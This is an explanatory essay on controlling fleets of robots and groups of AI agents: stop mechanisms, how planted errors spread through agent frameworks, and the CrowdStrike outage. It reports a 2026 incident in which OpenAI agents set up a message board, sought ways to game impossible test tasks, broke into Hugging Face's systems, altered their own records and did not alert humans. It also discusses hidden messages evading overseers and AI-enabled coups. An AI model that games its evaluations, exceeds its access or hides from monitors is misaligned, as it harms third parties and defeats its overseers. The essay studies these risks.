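| Staged stop | No | A stop command that is itself a mistake | Slow |
| Local stop button | Yes | An agent that does not respond to remote commands | Handles one agent at a time |
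| Independent stop channel | Yes, if the two channels share no cause of failure | Loss of the main channel | More ways to trigger a false stop |
| Expiring permission | Yes | Agents that miss the stop command | A long outage stops the whole fleet |

In a **staged stop**, the controller sends the stop command to one part of the fleet at a time. If a company stops 1,000 cars in ten batches, ten minutes apart, and the first batch blocks a bridge, the company can cancel the rest. If Baidu's engineers did order the cars in Wuhan to stop, trying the command on five cars first would probably have shown them the danger. But the last batch keeps driving for 90 minutes after the first command, so staging suits precautions, such as clearing the streets before a storm, and is too slow if the cars are already hurting people. Each car can also stop in stages, first taking no new passengers, then parking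 and finally switching off.

A **local stop button** needs no network, and the person who presses it can see what the agent is doing. However, it is too slow for a whole city. If each car takes one police officer ten minutes, including travel, 20 officers need 50 minutes to deal with 100 cars. A stop button would not have helped in Wuhan, because the cars had already stopped and the police needed a way to move them. A local control for robotaxis should therefore let an authorised person drive or push the car aside as well as stop it.

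An **independent stop channel** might be a separate radio link that carries only the stop signal. Suppose the main and second channels each fail on one occasion in 100. If the failures are independent, both channels fail together on one occasion in 10,000. But if both depend on the same phone masts, and the masts cause a tenth of the main channel's failures, they fail together on at least one occasion in 1,000. The second channel still prevents most stop failures, but joint failures are at least ten times as common as they would be with independent failures.

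An **expiring permission** lets an agent work only until a set time unless the controller renews it. To stop the fleet, the controller stops renewing permissions. This also stops the 10 agents out of 10,000 that miss a stop command. If permissions last five minutes, agents that receive no renewal stop within five minutes, even if no command reaches them.

A long outage still stops every agent, as it would under a stop-when-disconnected default. Designers can stagger the expiry times so that the agents don't all stop at once. Suppose 500 delivery robots have ten-minute permissions and renew them every five minutes, each at a different moment. If the server fails, no robot stops for the first five minutes, so a short outage stops none of them. After that, about 100 robots stop per minute. A robot whose permission is about to expire can use its last few minutes to get off the road.

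Expiring permissions depend on the part of the agent that checks the time. If a faulty program checks its own permission, it may continue after the permission has expired. A separate timer that cuts power to the wheels avoids this weakness, but it cannot park the robot first. A designer can use both, so that the program parks the robot when the permission expires and the timer cuts the power a minute later if the robot is still moving.

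## Do groups of language-model agents behave the same way?

Groups of language-model agents can have common-mode failures and overload their centre, as robot fleets can, but their messages also change what the agents treat as fact. A delivery robot that receives a stop command either stops or keeps moving. A language-model agent reads the command as text, and its response depends on the command, its task and everything else it has read so far. It may also repeat the command to other agents in different words, so a mistake can spread through the group even if the central channel carries it only once.

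### Orchestrators and message boards

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an orchestrator handled questions about company mergers. One worker agent researched news and regulation, another read the companies' official filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings into one answer.

Each worker sees only what the orchestrator sends it and returns only a message about its findings, so details can get lost in both directions. If a worker finds that a sales figure covers half a year but omits this from its message, the orchestrator may compare the figure with a full year's sales.

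The orchestrator has the opposite problem, because the text it reads keeps growing. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the orchestrator's work as a loop. It reads the user's question and all earlier results, picks the worker best suited to the next step, and adds that worker's output to its *context*, the text it will read next time.

On a shared message board, no agent has to decide what the others need. A worker could post the remark about the half-year figure, and any agent could read it. A post outlasts the agent that wrote it, so agents can cooperate even if they never run at the same time. But no agent has to check or combine the posts, so a false claim can stay on the board and mislead agents that arrive later.

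### The chance that an error survives

Suppose a report consists of n subtasks and one wrong subtask spoils it. Each worker makes an error with probability p, and the orchestrator finds and corrects each error with probability d. An error then survives in a given subtask with probability p(1 − d), and the chance that the report is wrong is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With ten subtasks and an error rate of 5 per cent, the results are:

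| Arrangement | Chance that the report is wrong |
|---|---:|
| Nobody checks the workers | 40% |
| The orchestrator catches 80% of errors | 10% |
| The same, but the orchestrator has a 5% chance of spoiling the report itself | 14% |

The orchestrator would do more harm than good only if it spoiled more than about a third of the reports. However, a larger job needs a much better checker. With 100 subtasks and the same 80 per cent detection rate, 63 per cent of reports would be wrong even if the orchestrator introduced no errors. To bring this back to 10 per cent, it would have to catch about 98 per cent of the workers' errors.

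*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses this reasoning to define an *amplification factor*, the group's chance of failure divided by one worker's. Without checks, the factor in the example is 8. A single agent that did all ten subtasks at the same error rate would also fail 40 per cent of the time, so a factor of 8 does not mean that dividing the work caused the failures.

The formula assumes that the workers' errors are independent and that the orchestrator's detection rate is the same for every subtask. Both assumptions are probably false for agents that run on the same model. If the ten workers always made errors in the same reports, only 5 per cent of unchecked reports would be wrong. But an orchestrator on that model may miss the mistakes its workers tend to make. If it caught 40 per cent of independent errors instead of 80, about 26 per cent of reports would be wrong. The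 true figure could therefore be higher or lower than the formula's answer.

### Five arrangements on six sets of tasks

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group on web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line tasks. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each group had the same total computing budget as a single agent. In the "independent" groups, workers could not communicate, and an aggregator joined their answers without comparing them.

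| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Coordination overhead | Error amplification in the record of the run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent workers | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Workers that debate with each other | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Orchestrator and workers | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator, with some contact between workers | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

The figures 17.2 and 4.4, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the records of the runs, measure the extra work that coordination failures cause. They do not show that an orchestrator prevents about three quarters of failures. The independent workers failed at 63.0 per cent of tasks, only about 1.2 times the single agents' rate of 53.4 per cent.

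*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* compares its theory with these figures, whose ratio is about 3.9. The formula can give a similar ratio if the orchestrator catches roughly three quarters of errors. But its amplification factor cannot exceed the number of workers, and the groups in the main analysis had at most four agents, so the factor of 17.2 must be a different quantity. The similar ratio is therefore not evidence for the formula.

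On average, an orchestrator made almost no difference to the number of tasks completed, but its effect varied widely between tasks. On financial analysis, central coordination raised the success rate from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent, because workers could research separate questions at the same time. On Minecraft planning, it cut the rate from 56.8 to 28.2 per cent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft an object in three turns. The orchestrator split this work into separate jobs, including checking an inventory that every agent could already see.

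Central coordination did reduce some kinds of mistake. With an orchestrator, agents overlooked previously established facts in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for single agents. This fits the formula's assumption that a central check catches workers' errors. Extra agents tended not to help once a single agent completed more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, so results may be less favourable for groups of newer models. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

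### Who causes the failures?

Zhu and colleagues examined failures in systems for research, programming, web browsing and document retrieval. They attributed 32.4 per cent of the failures to workers and a "substantial majority" to the orchestrator.

To study why orchestrators fail, they built a system with seven workers and collected 679 tasks of up to 20 steps. At each step they measured the orchestrator's uncertainty about which worker to use. If it gives worker i the probability p_i, its uncertainty is the *entropy*

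H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

This is 0 when the orchestrator is certain and about 2.8 when all seven workers seem equally suitable. Zhu and colleagues model the change over time as

H(t) = A e^(−γt) sin(ωt + φ) + k ln(t + 1) + H₀

The first term describes swings that fade as the orchestrator tries different workers and settles on a plan. The middle term describes the growing context, and H₀ is the model's uncertainty regardless of the task. The middle term keeps growing, but ever more slowly: it rises as much between steps 3 and 7 as between steps 1 and 3. According to this formula, the orchestrator's uncertainty about its next move eventually rises during a long job, even if the job is going well. Zhu and colleagues also report that models that are good at long chains of reasoning often did badly as orchestrators, which they attribute to limited space in the context.

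How much blame the workers and the orchestrator each receive depends on the rule an analyst uses to assign it. In the example where 14 per cent of reports are wrong, about two thirds of the wrong reports contain a worker's error that the orchestrator missed. An analyst who blames whichever agent made the mistake would hold the workers responsible for most of the wrong reports, while one who blames the last agent that could have caught it would hold the orchestrator responsible for all of them.

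Kim and colleagues found that, on web research, strong workers with a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers with a strong orchestrator, whichever company's models they used. With Anthropic's models, strong workers succeeded 42 per cent of the time under a weak orchestrator and 32 per cent under a strong one. This seems to conflict with the bottleneck account, but the two findings are compatible if orchestrators fail often and a generally stronger model does not fix the problem. Zhu and colleagues' result about reasoning models also suggests this. If so, a company would gain more from shorter contexts or better checks than from a more capable orchestrator.

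### How a planted error reaches every agent

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one false statement through six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions. Then they counted the agents whose output used or relied on the notice, leaving out any that mentioned it only to reject it.

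In five of the six frameworks, the error reached every agent, even in some groups where certain agents were assigned to review the others' work. In chains, it advanced one agent at a time. In groups with a hub, it spread to the workers as soon as the hub adopted it. Where agents shared their messages with the whole group, it spread almost immediately.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a model from the study of epidemics. In each round, an agent's output passes the error to a given reader with probability β, and an agent that has the error drops it with probability δ. The matrix A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 elsewhere. If s lists each agent's probability of having the error, then while these probabilities are small,

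s(t+1) ≈ ((1 − δ)I + βA) s(t)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves s unchanged. The *spectral radius* ρ(A) is the size of A's largest eigenvalue. In the long run, the error is multiplied by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it grows if

βρ(A) > δ

Suppose β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers, ρ(A) is 2 and the error shrinks by 10% per round. If all five agents exchange messages with each other, ρ(A) is 4 and the error grows by 10% per round. Whether the same agents correct or amplify an error can therefore depend on how they are connected.

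The values Xie and colleagues fitted to their experiments are far from this borderline. In their preferred version of the model, β was between 0.37 and 0.92 and δ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had it. With these values, any network that contains a loop is above the threshold.

A group below the threshold is not necessarily safe. A one-way chain has no loop, so its spectral radius is 0 and the criterion never predicts growth. But an error at the start can travel to the last agent, which may be the one that writes the final answer.

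How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In one framework with a hub, an error planted in the hub reached all the agents, while one planted in a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of them. In another, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. These results strongly support the part of the formula that separates the workers' errors from the orchestrator's, because the orchestrator contains most of the workers' errors but not its own.

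Reviewers did better in Kim and colleagues' experiments, where groups whose agents checked each other's work made 22.7 per cent fewer factual errors than single agents. The difference is probably due to the kind of error, since a reviewer can recalculate a sum in a financial report but may have no evidence against a notice that appears in the system's own instructions.

Other tests by Xie and colleagues support this explanation. When they inserted a false claim in an ordinary message, it usually corrupted the final product in fewer than 12 per cent of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or as approved by an administrator, it did so in at least 85 per cent of runs in five of the frameworks. So the finding that an error reached every agent applies to errors that look authoritative, and a random slip by one worker may not spread that far.

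Xie and colleagues also tested a program that splits each message into separate claims and blocks any that conflict with claims it has already confirmed. It kept the error out of the final product in at least 89 per cent of runs without changing who communicates with whom. In the model, such checks lower β, and early corrections raise δ.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

These experiments used small groups that their designers had connected on purpose. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents connected themselves while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation the same day. The investigation was by two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research,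 who had spent six days at OpenAI.

Agents had built a similar channel before. In May, during training, an agent needed a file it did not have, so it left a note requesting the file in a shared service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found such notes and began to write their own. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an evaluation in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later, the agents' heavy traffic made the service unavailable. OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages, and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet recognise how significant the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs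 and failed to act on them.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had found its task impossible posted a request for help on what became the main board. Many other agents had the same difficulty. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

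About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the founder but far more computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and it became a key coordinator of the group's work. Other agents subdivided its assignments. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

Many of the agents were looking for a way to get a passing score on impossible tasks. They assumed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI used no such scorer, so hundreds of agents spent days on an obstacle that did not exist. This resembles the false consensus that Xie and colleagues studied, and the founder's notes did pass the assumption to the coordinator. But agents had also read a paper about ExploitGym that suggested the same assumption,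 so METR's account does not show how many got it from the board.

This search led agents to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find information about the scorer. On 11 July, after one agent reported a way into the company's systems and another confirmed it, hundreds of agents dropped other work to join in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board in that period took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700.

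Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended them. Activity then fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. The fall is weak evidence that the group depended on its coordinators, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the attack had found little of use about the scorer.

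The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July. The next day, it concluded that its agents were the likely source, informed Hugging Face and took its first steps to contain them. That was nine days after the intrusion began and twelve after the main board started, and most of the delay was in detecting the problem.

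### What the board added

Agents could post useful findings on the board for others to reproduce and build on. They also ran experiments that helped the group but were of little use to themselves. An agent normally stops running once it submits its answer, so it cannot learn from the scoring, but other agents on the board could use what its final experiment revealed. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own tasks to provide such information, occasionally under pressure from others. METR believes the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

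The agents also invented rules for working together. They announced holds on shared equipment, gave each other a chance to veto risky steps and later began signing messages to prevent impersonation. These rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and went ahead when nobody replied.

The board may have weakened restraint as well. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One of them continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did. However, an objection on the board did work once. An agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to a dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the email was never sent.

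The board helped investigators as a central channel would, because it held most of the conversation in one place. METR could match messages to the agents that wrote them and reconstruct who had assigned what to whom. OpenAI could have used the same record earlier if someone had been watching it and understood it. That would be much harder with agents that exchange private messages through many routes.

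The reports cannot establish how much of the attack was due to the board. Impossible tasks, large computing budgets, disabled safeguards and an unusually persistent model also contributed, and agents had tried to get round their limits before they could communicate with each other. The attack's rapid growth does not prove that agents copied each other either. About 95 per cent of them ran on the same internal OpenAI model and had similar tasks, so many may have made the same choice independently once they read the same news.

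METR's evidence has further gaps. It covers a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July. It leaves out tens of thousands of agents that ran at the same time but did not use the board, so the share that joined the attack is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do. Some agents had altered small parts of their own records as tests. There was also so much text that METR had to leave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of these agents' errors and expects that it missed others.

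A direct test would give the same tasks and budgets to two sets of agents, one with a board and one without. METR could not run this test because it had no access to the internal model.

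## Could a fault or takeover at the centre cause a catastrophe?

Suppose that 10,000 delivery robots in one city receive a command to drive into the road at full speed. For such a command to cause a catastrophe, meaning many deaths or the loss of a service that lives depend on, six conditions must hold together:

| Condition | What could break it |
|---|---|
| There are many agents | Small or separate fleets |
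| The agents can do serious harm | Low weight, low speed, no weapons |
| One command path reaches them all | Several controllers that share no software |
| They accept a wrong or hostile command | Onboard checks, such as barrier functions |
| The harm happens faster than people detect it | Commands that go to a few agents first |
| Nobody can stop the agents by another route | Independent timers and local stop buttons |

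The argument may look weak because the catastrophe happens only if every condition holds. Suppose the robots accept one harmful command in ten, detection is too slow for one in ten of those, and the independent stop fails for one in ten of the commands detected too late. Then only one harmful command in 1,000 leads to catastrophe.

However, a single cause can defeat several defences. Someone who takes over the centre may also be able to silence its alarms and block its stop command. If detection and stopping each fail half the time during a takeover, the figure rises to one in 40.

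Many fleets cannot do serious harm. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 13 miles per hour carries about 840 joules of energy. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 230 times as much, so the same wrong command can do far more harm in a robotaxi fleet.

### The CrowdStrike update

The best-documented accident of this kind involved ordinary computers. The security company CrowdStrike sells a program that monitors customers' machines for attacks and regularly receives new data files from a central server. On 19 July 2024, a faulty file crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike released it at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. That is an average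 of about 109,000 devices for each minute the file was available.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Some kept crashing and could not stay online long enough to receive the correction through the channel that had delivered the fault. CrowdStrike's *Tech Alert Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) therefore gave customers a separate workaround.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that the number of the company's Windows installations online was more than 97 per cent of its level before the update by the afternoon of 24 July, and about 99 per cent by the afternoon of 29 July. The later date is 10.8 days after CrowdStrike withdrew the update, about 200 times as long as the 78 minutes the withdrawal took. The percentages include computers that never crashed, and the number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from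 week to week, so they do not measure how many machines had been repaired.

A robot fleet could have the same problem. If a bad update stopped 10,000 robots from starting and each repair took 15 minutes, a team of 20 technicians would need 125 working hours to fix them all. A quick stop command would not shorten the repairs, because the harm would come from machines that had already stopped, as in the Wuhan robotaxi stoppage.

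The outage disrupted hospitals, where failures can endanger patients' lives. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which it had data, or 34 per cent. Of the affected hospital services, 58.1 per cent recovered within six hours, but 7.8 per cent were out for more than 48 hours. The study detected these failures by scanning the hospitals' systems over the internet, which cannot show whether patients were harmed.

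The file got through because the program that should have rejected it had a bug. CrowdStrike also relied on earlier tests and on four previous releases of the same type that had worked. Four successful releases are weak evidence because, even if they were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 53 per cent.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its program in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. These safeguards did not cover the data files, because the company sent them out quickly to counter new threats. It has since promised to send these files to a small group first. If it had sent the faulty file to 1 per cent of the affected machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. In a real attack, however, the other 99 per cent would wait longer for protection.

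### What researchers have shown with Unitree robots

An attacker, unlike a fault, can choose when to act and try to hide. The evidence that someone could take over a robot fleet is weaker than the evidence for accidents, and it often mixes demonstrations with inferences.

*Hacking Embodied AI*, a May 2026 report by Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, collects other researchers' findings about Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. Researchers found a flaw in the wireless set-up of several models that could give someone within radio range full control of a robot. Demonstrations at GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, indicated that an attack could spread from one robot to others nearby, even if they were not in use. Researchers also found that one humanoid, the G1, sent sensor data to outside servers every five minutes without its operator's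 knowledge.

Recorded Future infers from these findings that an attacker could control many units of a fleet at once. This seems plausible for robots in one warehouse, but short-range radio does not reach a robot in another city. The report's most dramatic case, in which hijacked robots enter a restricted part of a munitions factory, is hypothetical. Its claim that a major incident with AI-driven robots is "almost certain" in the next decade is a forecast rather than a finding.

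The attack that spreads from robot to robot does not use a central channel. It would threaten a swarm with no controller as much as a fleet with one, so it is poor evidence that central coordination is the problem.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that researchers ran an AI security program on a G1, and that the program mapped the manufacturer's cloud systems and prepared an attack on them. The researchers did not carry out the attack, so the work does not show that it would have succeeded or given them control of other robots. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can break into a real company's servers, but those servers did not control robots.

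Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET worries more about a fleet's shared services than about single robots. He told Md Nur, in *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet*, that an attacker who compromised a shared login service, management platform or update channel might not need access to any robot. CrowdStrike's accident supports his point about update channels, because one file reached millions of machines. ESET and Recorded Future both sell protection against such attacks, so their forecasts deserve some caution, but the demonstrated flaws are real.

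### Air conditioners and the power grid

Agents that are individually harmless may be dangerous together if they share a fragile system. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker who controls many high-power internet-connected appliances, such as air conditioners and water heaters. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak, a 1 per cent increase in demand started a cascade of line failures that cut off 86 per cent of the load. About 210,000 air conditioners could produce that increase.

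Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019) that grids have protections that limit the damage. For example, if demand exceeds supply, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and automatic switches disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest. Huang and colleagues included such protections in a model of a large North American regional grid with more than 5,000 connection points. Attacks could still split the modelled grid or force it to disconnect customers, but a large variety of them did not cause a complete blackout.

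The reply makes a nationwide blackout from appliances look much less likely than the Polish simulation suggests, but it does not rule one out, because the two studies modelled different grids and protections sometimes fail. When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, automatic disconnection started but could not prevent the collapse. That blackout began with a rise in voltage, not an attack on appliances, so it shows only that this protection can fail.

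The protections also illustrate an independent means of stopping. The switches measure the frequency themselves, so they need no outside message and no information about which appliances have been hijacked. A robot fleet has no natural signal like grid frequency that every part can measure, so its designers have to build a substitute, such as a speed limiter on each wheel.

### Discarding extreme values

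A single hijacked agent can mislead a group that has no central controller. Suppose five delivery robots use the averaging rule to agree on a speed, and each receives the values of all the others. Four robots follow the rule, starting at 4, 5, 5 and 6 km/h, but the hijacked fifth always reports 50, so the other four gradually approach 50.

Methods of *resilient consensus* prevent this by having each agent ignore suspicious values. In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) analyse a rule designed to tolerate up to F bad neighbours. In every round, each agent discards the F highest values above its own and the F lowest values below it. If there are fewer than F values on either side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

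With F = 1, all four honest robots discard the report of 50. The robot at 4 km/h has nothing below its own value to discard, so it averages 4, 5, 5 and 6 and moves to 5 km/h. The other three also discard the 4, average 5, 5 and 6, and move to about 5.3 km/h.

The honest robots can never leave the range from 4 to 6, however the bad robot behaves. If it reports a value above all the honest ones, everyone discards that value as the highest. If they keep its value, that value lies between values that honest robots hold. The bad robot can still pull the group towards 4 or 6 by reporting a plausible value, so the rule doesn't protect the group if 4 or 6 is itself dangerous.

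The agents also need enough connections to reach agreement after discarding extreme values. Suppose ten robots form two groups of five, and each robot hears the other four in its group and one partner in the other group. One group drives at 4 km/h and the other at 6 km/h. With F = 1, every robot discards its partner's value as extreme, so the groups never agree, even though no robot is faulty. Yet the network is well connected in the ordinary sense, because splitting it would require removing at least five robots.

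LeBlanc and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure called *robustness*. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate subgroups of agents, at least one subgroup contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that subgroup. If r is at least 2F + 1, the honest agents reach agreement even when each has up to F bad neighbours. A network in which every agent hears every other agent needs at least 4F + 1 agents to meet this condition, so it takes five agents to tolerate one bad agent and 41 to tolerate ten.

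In a fleet with one controller, each robot receives only one speed order and has nothing to compare it with. The company could run three controllers and have each robot obey the middle value, so that orders of 5, 5 and 50 km/h would result in 5 km/h. This works if one controller has a fault or is taken over by an attacker, but it fails if all three run the same program and calculate the same wrong speed, or if one update service can change all three.

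### Military swarms under jamming

Armed robots can do serious harm by design, so the other conditions matter more for them. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, working for the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, compared the ways of passing a human command to a swarm. Their report, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), *Swarm Robotics*, describes four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who receives the command | Weakness |
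|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One robot, which gives each of the others its task | An attack on that robot could cripple the swarm |
| Hierarchical | Several leaders, each with its own squad | Instructions take longer to spread as the group grows |
| Ensemble-level | Every robot, by broadcast, and each decides how to carry it out | Specific actions may be hard to predict |
| Behavioural | Every robot, which then runs a behaviour from its stored library | The library may have nothing for an unexpected situation |

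A centralised swarm can survive the loss of its controller if another robot takes over, for instance the one with the lowest tail number. This doesn't protect against hijacking, because a hijacked controller is still working and nothing triggers the succession. In the broadcast arrangement, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe as having no single point of failure, no single robot is essential, but a false broadcast would still reach all of them. A stored library may protect better against false commands. If it contains only "search this area" and "return", no command can make the swarm attack unless someone changes the library.

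Commanders can also limit where and when a swarm operates. When the US Air Force tested 103 small Perdix drones, its planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths during the flight, so the planners had to assign them a "box" of airspace instead. A drone can keep to such a limit without a radio link if it stores the limit and can still determine its position and the time.

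Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that swarms were not yet operational. Small swarms have since been used in combat. The Wall Street Journal's *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) reports that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. These typically involved three drones, far fewer than the thousands that a large swarm under one command would have.

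Jamming is a strong reason to have drones make more decisions on board. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimates that autonomous navigation raises a drone's chance of reaching its target from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, because the drone no longer needs a constant link to its pilot. Wartime figures like these are hard to verify.

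More autonomy makes one of the conditions for catastrophe less likely and another more likely. A drone that accepts no radio commands after launch cannot be given a hostile one, so a takeover at the centre does less damage. It also cannot be ordered to turn back, so a mistake made before launch is harder to correct. Limiting how long each drone can operate would help, but an army that expects long missions has a reason to set a long limit.

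### Command without soldiers

A central channel could also be dangerous when it works as its owner intends. Rulers have historically needed many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd or warn others of a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, because a leader with machines that follow orders would need far less human cooperation.

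The more people a takeover needs, the more likely it is that one of them will expose it. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 soldiers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. If five technicians can command an equally strong robot force, and each has the same 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret 95 per cent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the protection that soldiers give, because real soldiers influence each other and many have taken part in coups.

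A single command path could reduce this risk because it gives a parliament or court one place to impose rules. Every order to a robot force could go into a log that the commander cannot edit, and dangerous orders could require several approvals. If each of five officials, deciding independently, had a 10 per cent chance of approving an unlawful order, requiring three approvals would lower the chance of it passing to about 0.9 per cent. Independently commanded forces would each need such a system, and any one of them might lack proper checks.

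This reply depends on who appoints the officials and controls the log. If the leader chooses all five, they are not independent and the extra signatures add little. A technically decentralised force can also concentrate power. A thousand robots loyal to one commander remove the need for soldiers whether they make their own decisions or wait for central orders.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that merging Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most human intellectual work, would probably be harmful on balance because of the risk of concentrated power. It stresses that this judgement is very uncertain. The worry about concentration seems at least as strong for a robot force, which has physical power that an AI project lacks, and this strengthens the case for independent approvals.

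### Would many independent controllers be safer?

Dividing control among many owners removes the single command path but creates other dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents fail: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. The report treats automated warehouses, many of which have a central coordinator, as highly controlled settings that avoid the most severe of these risks.

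In one of its experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle in simulated traffic. When neither had special training, they failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one had learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, following an Indian convention, they failed in 31. The researchers chose opposite rules on purpose and used models that are now old, so the result is weak evidence of how often real cars would fail. One controller could solve the problem of conflicting rules by telling every car which way to move.

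Hammond and colleagues warn that agents running on the same few models may fail in the same way, and they suggest using more varied models and releasing updates gradually. Variety can protect against a shared fault, but it can also cause coordination to fail. A company might get most of the benefits of both uniformity and variety by giving its fleet one set of traffic rules but several independently written programs to detect obstacles.

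Separate owners do not prevent an attack from spreading, either. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of up to one million simulated agents, in which harmful instructions planted in one agent spread through ordinary contacts. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the group's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, reaching one million would take about 20 steps. A central broadcast would take one, but 20 steps may still leave people too little time to respond.

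A system with one controller is easier to audit. Hammond and colleagues consider a single AI system comparatively simple to secure because there is mainly one thing to monitor. Responsibility for harm is also easier to assign. A court may struggle to divide the blame for an accident caused by agents from several owners, but if one operator runs the whole fleet, the court would naturally start with that operator.

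An auditor who examines only the controller may miss what the agents know. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares an AI supervisor to an employer whose workers have information the employer lacks. The arrangement works if the agents report truthfully, but an agent with its own goal might not. Even an auditor who reads every message may miss what the agents hide in them. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model in 26 per cent of attempts without an equally capable overseer detecting them. Newer models could be better at hiding messages, detecting them, or both.

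Researchers disagree about how serious these dangers are. Eric Drexler argued in 2022 that developers could prevent collusion fairly easily, for instance by restricting how agents communicate and giving them different training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues answer that hardly anyone has tested how well safety methods withstand collusion. This lack of testing is a good reason to doubt that the problem is solved, but it is not evidence that the restrictions would fail.

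Their report acknowledges that it almost entirely leaves out the benefits of groups of agents, such as greater robustness and wider access to AI, so it cannot show that the risks outweigh them. It also says that researchers still need to identify the specific causal pathways that would lead to harm. Without these, a regulator has little guidance on which dangers to address first.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the report, thinks later events have borne out the warning that agents can do together what a safeguard would stop one of them from doing. Its *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* gives the example of a hacking group that used Anthropic's model Claude for cyber espionage. The group had some agents split the work into harmless-looking tasks and others carry them out. The foundation is not an independent judge of its own report, but the case does support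 the warning. It does not support the fear that agents would start such a campaign by themselves, because people planned this one.
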